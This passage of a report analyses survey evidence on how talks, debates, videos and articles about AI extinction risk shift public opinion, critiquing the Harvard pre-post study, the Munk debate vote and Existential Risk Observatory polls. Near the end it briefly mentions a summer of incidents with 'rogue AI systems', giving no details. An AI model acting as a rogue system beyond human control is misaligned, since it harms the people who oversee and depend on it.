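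| Blaze Media, September 2026 | AI development should pause | 58% | 44% |
| Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |

"Left" and "right" refer to party in some rows and to ideology or past vote in others, so small differences between rows mean little. The two YouGov rows are the most useful because they use the same groups. The gap opened because concern rose by 19 points among liberals and barely changed among conservatives.

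President Trump's response may have widened the gap, since he called the September warnings a hoax and people often take cues from their party's leader. But it can't be the whole explanation, because YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* had already found in March 2026 that Democrats were more worried than Republicans that some technology would end the human race (46% to 37%). Republican politicians also don't all agree with Trump. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana has proposed a law that would make companies build a "kill switch" into their models.

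The division is still much milder than on many political issues. Most Trump voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and most people in both parties told AP-NORC that the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. The parties disagree more about slowing AI development. In Engagious' groups, conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but grudgingly accepted particular rules, such as requiring companies to report dangerous incidents.

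## What talks change in their audiences

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard to hear Nate Soares argue that building a superintelligence would get everyone killed. He spoke for about 13 minutes, slightly less than Harris or Bengio took at TED. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees could scan a code to take the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

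A study by Kestin and Soares comes closest to measuring what a live talk on AI risk does to its audience. It is a *pre-post study*, which questions the same people before and after a message, often without a comparison group. Kestin and Soares asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and they could match the before and after answers of 89 people. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

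Apart from one person who had heard nothing about the subject before, and who also went up, the audience divides like this:

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

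The groups started from similar estimates, so the differences between them arose during the event. The most likely reason is that people who knew the subject had already heard Soares's arguments. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have gained more from Kestin's objections, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and so may be better able to understand what people want.

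Two people are too few to show that the talk made experts less worried. But the experts probably were harder to persuade. More than a third of the other attendees became more worried, and if the experts had been equally likely to, there would have been only about a 1% chance that none of the ten would. The survey asked about familiarity only after the talk, though, which could explain some of this pattern. Someone who had just heard a lot of new arguments may have realised how little they knew and answered "a little".

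### Why the median rose by 20 points and the mean by 6

Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range.

With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer when all the answers are in order. It can only be one of seven midpoints, so it either stays the same or jumps. If 44 people had put the risk above 60% before the event and 45 did so afterwards, one person's changed answer would have moved the median from 50% to 70%. More than one person changed their answer at Harvard, but the size of the jump still mostly reflects how far apart the midpoints are.

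The mean includes all 89 people, 54 of whom didn't change. The other 35 had a net average rise of about 16 points, which comes to just over 6 points across the whole group. The share who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%, or by about seven people. "Six points" is therefore a fairer summary than "twenty points", though the ranges make it imprecise too. Someone who went from 42% to 58% is counted as unchanged, while someone who went from 59% to 61% is counted as rising 20 points.

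People also became more confident in their estimates, with the share who felt very or completely confident rising from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most among those who had known little beforehand. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but the added confidence isn't obviously a good thing. AI researchers' own estimates vary widely, and a newcomer who has heard one side's best speaker for an hour has little reason to feel sure.

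### How far to trust the Harvard result

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and arrived with a mean estimate about three times that of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates given the same statement in a 2024 survey. This self-selection makes it hard to say how the talk would affect a less willing audience, though it casts little doubt on whether these 89 people changed their answers.

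Another problem is that 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because the talk annoyed or bored them. Even if none of the 40 changed their minds, 29 of 129 people (22%) would still have gone up.

There was no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed if people had spent the hour listening to something else. In Grace's poll of written arguments, 20% of people went up and 15% went down, which suggests that asking twice moves answers in both directions. At Harvard the changes were far more lopsided. Kestin and Soares calculate that their result is 3,734 times more likely under the hypothesis that upward changes were more common than under the hypothesis that people were equally likely to move either way. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the calculation doesn't show whether people moved because the arguments convinced them or because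 they felt they ought to.

Both authors were also on the stage. Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and then co-wrote the paper that measured its success. The results are easier to trust because the polling was anonymous and the authors published the exact questions and the unflattering result for experts. The bigger worry is that published cases are likely to be better than average, since a speaker whose audience left unmoved would have had less reason to write a paper about it.

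The survey also can't show how much of any change in answers came from Soares's 13-minute speech and how much came from the question session afterward, because people responded only before he began and after the last question.

### A debate with both sides on stage

On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian debating series, put the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" to an audience. Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against. Each gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements.

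Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the sceptics as the winners because the audience swung three points towards them. Support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, while opposition rose from 33% to 36%.

The second vote is not very reliable. Von Wendt (2023) explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system broke down, so the organisers asked people to vote by email, and nobody outside knows how many did. The recording first showed 61% to 39%, which the organisers later corrected. Von Wendt also counted raised hands among the people behind the stage and found nearly a tie. He had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily and says he is biased, so he had no motive to make their defeat look worse.

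The audience at the Munk debate swung three points towards the sceptics, but the totals don't show how many people changed their minds. A notice from Munk Debates (2023) misreads the swing when it says that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions. The swing would also have been three points if 20% of people had switched to the sceptics and 17% had switched the other way. At the start, 92% had said they were willing to change their minds.

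Comparing the Munk debate with the Harvard survey doesn't establish that a warning works when the speaker has the stage and fails when an opponent answers it, because the two measured different things. The Munk audience voted yes or no on whether AI poses a threat, not on how large the threat is. Someone whose estimate fell from 60% to 20% during the debate could honestly have voted yes both times, and someone whose estimate rose from 1% to 10% could have voted no both times. The Harvard survey would have recorded both changes. Soares also faced objections, though from a moderator who wasn't trying to beat him. The first round of Grace's poll suggests that objections do weaken a warning, since estimates mostly fell when readers saw them next to the argument.

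Von Wendt guesses that the sceptics did well because LeCun may have seemed to hold the reasonable middle position. Bengio and Tegmark held almost the same view, Mitchell dismissed the risk outright, and LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible but said people would keep it under control. One reader of the post, however, reported that he had started out agreeing with the sceptics, heard nothing new from them, and moved towards Bengio.

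### Videos and articles

Most people encounter the argument on a screen, and the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of the risk, has tested its effect there. In December 2022, Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys for the organisation with 50 people each, some American and some Dutch. Participants answered questions before and after reading or watching one item about AI. According to Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

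Georgiadis used three videos:

- a compilation of warnings by Elon Musk
- a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie called "WE ARE ALL GOING TO D1E"
- a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's fears

The seven articles came from CNBC, Salon, Vox, *The Washington Post* and the Dutch newspapers *AD* and *Trouw*, with two from *Trouw*. None of the ten items was a TED talk or much like one, so the study is more about news and YouTube than lectures.

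Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. This is encouraging for speakers, but there were only three videos, so one very good one could make video seem more effective than it is. The CNN segment did especially well, which one reader attributed to Hawking's reputation. Another reader replied that CNBC's article was also mostly about Hawking and had an ordinary effect, and that most of the CNN segment was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who speaks very smoothly. If the second reader is right, the videos' advantage may be due to Barrat rather than the format.

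Georgiadis also asked people to list the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction. She counted someone as more aware if they listed AI after the item but not before, or ranked it higher than before. By that measure, an average of 40% became more aware, ranging from 26% to 64% across the ten items. However, she grouped people who moved AI down the list with those who left it where it was. People who answer carelessly will sometimes rank AI higher the second time, which counts as increased awareness, and those who carelessly rank it lower don't offset them. The change in the average estimate is more informative because it includes people whose estimates fell.

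In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items from CNBC, CNN, *The Economist*, *Time* and Fox News. *The Economist*'s item made 52% of its readers more aware, compared with 48% each for CNBC, CNN and an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*. Fox News' article and video had the lowest figures, at around 30%. Over 80% of participants had some trust in the first four outlets, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox groups. The Observatory therefore suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive.

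That is plausible but not well supported. With 50 people per item, two of these percentages have to differ by nearly 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so only the gap with Fox News is worth discussing. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* raised the average estimate of extinction by 11 points, more than any other item, while another *Time* article raised it by about 4. Readers of both trusted *Time*, so the difference must come from the articles themselves or from chance. The Fox video also raised estimates about as much as *The Economist* did.

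Longer articles tended to raise awareness more than shorter ones. The same was true of videos, but the difference was slight, and there were exceptions to both patterns. The Observatory recruited all its participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. One researcher warned that Prolific's users are unusually educated and liberal, with 74% having voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. That is another reason to expect a poor score for Fox News.

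### Answering to please the researcher

People who are asked the same question before and after a talk warning about AI can easily guess which answer the researcher is hoping for. Psychologists call changes that come from such guesses *demand effects*. The psychologist Martin Orne described the problem in 1962, after finding out how far people would go for an experimenter. He gave volunteers a huge stack of sums and told them to tear up each sheet when they had finished it. Many carried on for hours, apparently because they assumed the task had a purpose.

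Some study designs are more prone to demand effects than others. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 people read one of four short texts about AI risk and then asked how the text had changed their concern. 79% said they were more concerned, and about as many said they were more in favour of regulation. He concludes that public opinion on AI risk is easy to influence. But he asked people to report a change instead of measuring one, and someone who was already worried could well answer "more concerned" just to express that worry. The first 20 participants were also his friends and family. Grace asked people for an estimate before and after, and only 20% raised theirs. The two studies used different texts and different people, but the difference in how they asked probably explains much of the gap.

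Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience may have felt social pressure. Answering anonymously reduced that pressure, since nobody at Harvard had to tell Soares he hadn't persuaded them, but didn't eliminate it, because people also like to think they listened and learned something.

Demand effects may matter less in randomised experiments. In 2019, Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson reran five online survey experiments with over 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. The results hardly changed, and even paying people to give the expected answer didn't reliably produce it. This is reassuring about the Oxford experiment on fear and hope and the headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which warnings about extinction raised perceived risk. It is less so about answers people give in a lecture hall with the speaker still on stage, or when they answer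 the same question twice within minutes.

So some of the change is very likely real, but the pre-post studies probably overstate it, and nobody has measured by how much.

### Whether the change lasts

Kestin and Soares didn't contact their audience again, and the Observatory measured only short-term effects in its two studies. In his summary of Georgiadis's study, Otto writes that previous research found that about half of such effects persist, but he gives no source. If half of the rise she measured lasted, the average estimate would settle at about 17%, roughly 3.5 percentage points above where it started.

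Other research makes "about half" a reasonable guess for how much of a talk's effect lasts. In 2018, Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby published an experiment in which people read newspaper opinion articles on subjects such as taxes and infrastructure. Roughly half of the initial effect remained after ten days, and it faded little more over the rest of the month. On AI, the best evidence is still Scott Alexander's test of four essays, in which about two-thirds of the effect remained after a month. But his readers already followed the subject and probably kept encountering it. A TED viewer who never hears about superintelligence again might forget the talk sooner.

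A month is also a short time, because speakers want people to remember the argument years later, when a law comes up or a company asks for their trust. By then most listeners will have heard from people who think the danger is exaggerated, and no study has followed audience members while they heard those opposing views.

An organiser could test at modest cost whether a talk changes its audience. Suppose 1,000 people sign up to watch a recorded talk. A random half would watch it this week, and the rest would watch a talk on another subject. A month later, all of them would get a general survey under a different name, with a question about AI somewhere in the middle and perhaps an invitation to write to their representative. Comparing the two groups would separate the talk's effect from the effect of news during that month. Disguising the survey would reduce demand effects, in which people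 give the answers they think the organiser wants. Responses to the invitation would show whether anyone acted.

### What Americans name without a prompt

The Observatory has also tracked opinion among people who had not just read or watched something it gave them. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts people as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they only write "technology". Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results:

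| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Latest survey, 2026 | 34% |

The first two figures come from participants in the two media studies, before they saw anything. Unlike most poll questions, this kind of question has the advantage that people have to come up with AI themselves. If a pollster asks, "How worried are you that AI will end humanity?", some people will say they're worried about something they had never thought of before.

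About 300 people took part each time, so the latest rise, from 24% in December 2025 to 34%, needs to be checked against the margin of error. That margin is about 4.8 points for the first figure and 5.4 for the second. The margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 7 points, so the true rise was probably between 3 and 17 points. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred.

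So the share very probably rose, at least among the kind of people who answer these surveys. The claim in the post's title that "the curve is steepening" is much less certain, and the Observatory calls it more speculative in the text. If the latest rise was 3 points, it was no faster than the previous rise of 9 points in 20 months, but if it was 17, it was much faster.

The margin of error covers only chance variation in a random sample of Americans, but the respondents were people who sign up to answer surveys for money. They spend a lot of time online and may have taken part in other studies about AI. The Observatory admits that some participants didn't take the questions seriously or contradicted themselves, and that the 34% isn't very meaningful by itself. The trend is more useful, since the same kind of people answered the same question each time.

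Naming AI also doesn't mean someone expects it to kill everyone. Respondents have to name three events, and after nuclear war and climate change many will be looking for a third. A respondent could write "AI" while thinking the chance is one in a thousand.

It would be wrong to credit this rise to talks. The Observatory didn't report asking people where they had heard about the risk, and far bigger events happened in the same years. ChatGPT had only just come out at the time of the first survey, and by the second, at least 80% of participants in every group had heard of it. For 2026, the Observatory guesses that the change came from faster progress and a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems, which the media covered heavily.

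The view counts are also too small to explain the rise. An increase from 7% to 34% would mean about 70 million more American adults if it held for the whole country. The TED pages for Bostrom's and Harris's talks, two of the best known, had fewer than 11 million views worldwide between them, and many of those dated from before 2022. Talks could still have mattered indirectly, by giving journalists, politicians and AI researchers ideas they later repeated to much larger audiences. This might even be their most important effect, but a survey of the public can't detect it.

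### Concern, regulation and priorities

Larger polls with better samples show less change. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 Americans how they felt about the growing use of AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. But Pew had already found 52% in August 2023, so general concern hardly changed over three years in which the share naming AI as an extinction risk more than doubled. Pew ran the poll before the July attack on Hugging Face, and its question covers every kind of worry about AI. People who were already uneasy about AI in 2023 may have since found more serious reasons to be.

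For many, the reason is work. In the same Pew survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of American workers worry about technology making their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. This is another change that people could too easily attribute to a talk about extinction.

Chapman University's yearly survey of Americans' fears, which polled 1,221 adults in April 2026, found similar worries. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that 51.9% were afraid or very afraid of AI harming politics, the third most common fear, and 49.7% of AI harming the economy. Corrupt officials were the most common fear, at 61.1%. This was the first year in which the researchers asked specifically about AI, so the headline's claim that AI has entered the top ten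 for the first time doesn't show that fear of it has risen.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a nationally representative survey and found that by 2023 there was already wide support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems. Support was higher among people who saw more risk or trusted the government, and lower among those who trusted AI companies. The link between perceived risk and support fits the idea that a talk could raise support by making the risk seem larger, but the survey can't prove it, since people who already want regulation may be more willing to call AI dangerous.

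The Observatory's surveys found that some people who didn't name AI as an extinction risk still favoured a government-mandated pause. When 24% of respondents named it, Otto thought a majority was still unlikely to support laws aimed specifically at preventing extinction, as opposed to laws about jobs, for example.

Talks have not obviously changed how important people consider AI relative to other issues. The Argument (2026), an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June and found that 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Of all the voters polled, 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

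That leaves about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, the figure was 5–6%. Rounding makes these numbers approximate, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on what people most wanted politicians to deal with. This fits the complaint in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction haven't led to lasting mobilisation.

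The Harvard survey's question about priorities is a weak test. Kestin and Soares asked whether the world should treat reducing the risk from AI as a priority, on a level with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, close to the maximum. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% of voters had agreed with the same sentence. It is easy to agree with, because a person can have any number of global priorities. When people can list only two issues, they have to leave something out, and most leave out AI.

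Some of those people may be consistent. The published summary of the poll gives no date for the extinction, and a voter who expects it in 200 years can reasonably worry more about rent. Others may think no politician could do anything about it. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affecting their own lives.

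The attack on Hugging Face came about six weeks after that poll and kept the danger in the news for months. Even so, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities in late October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections.
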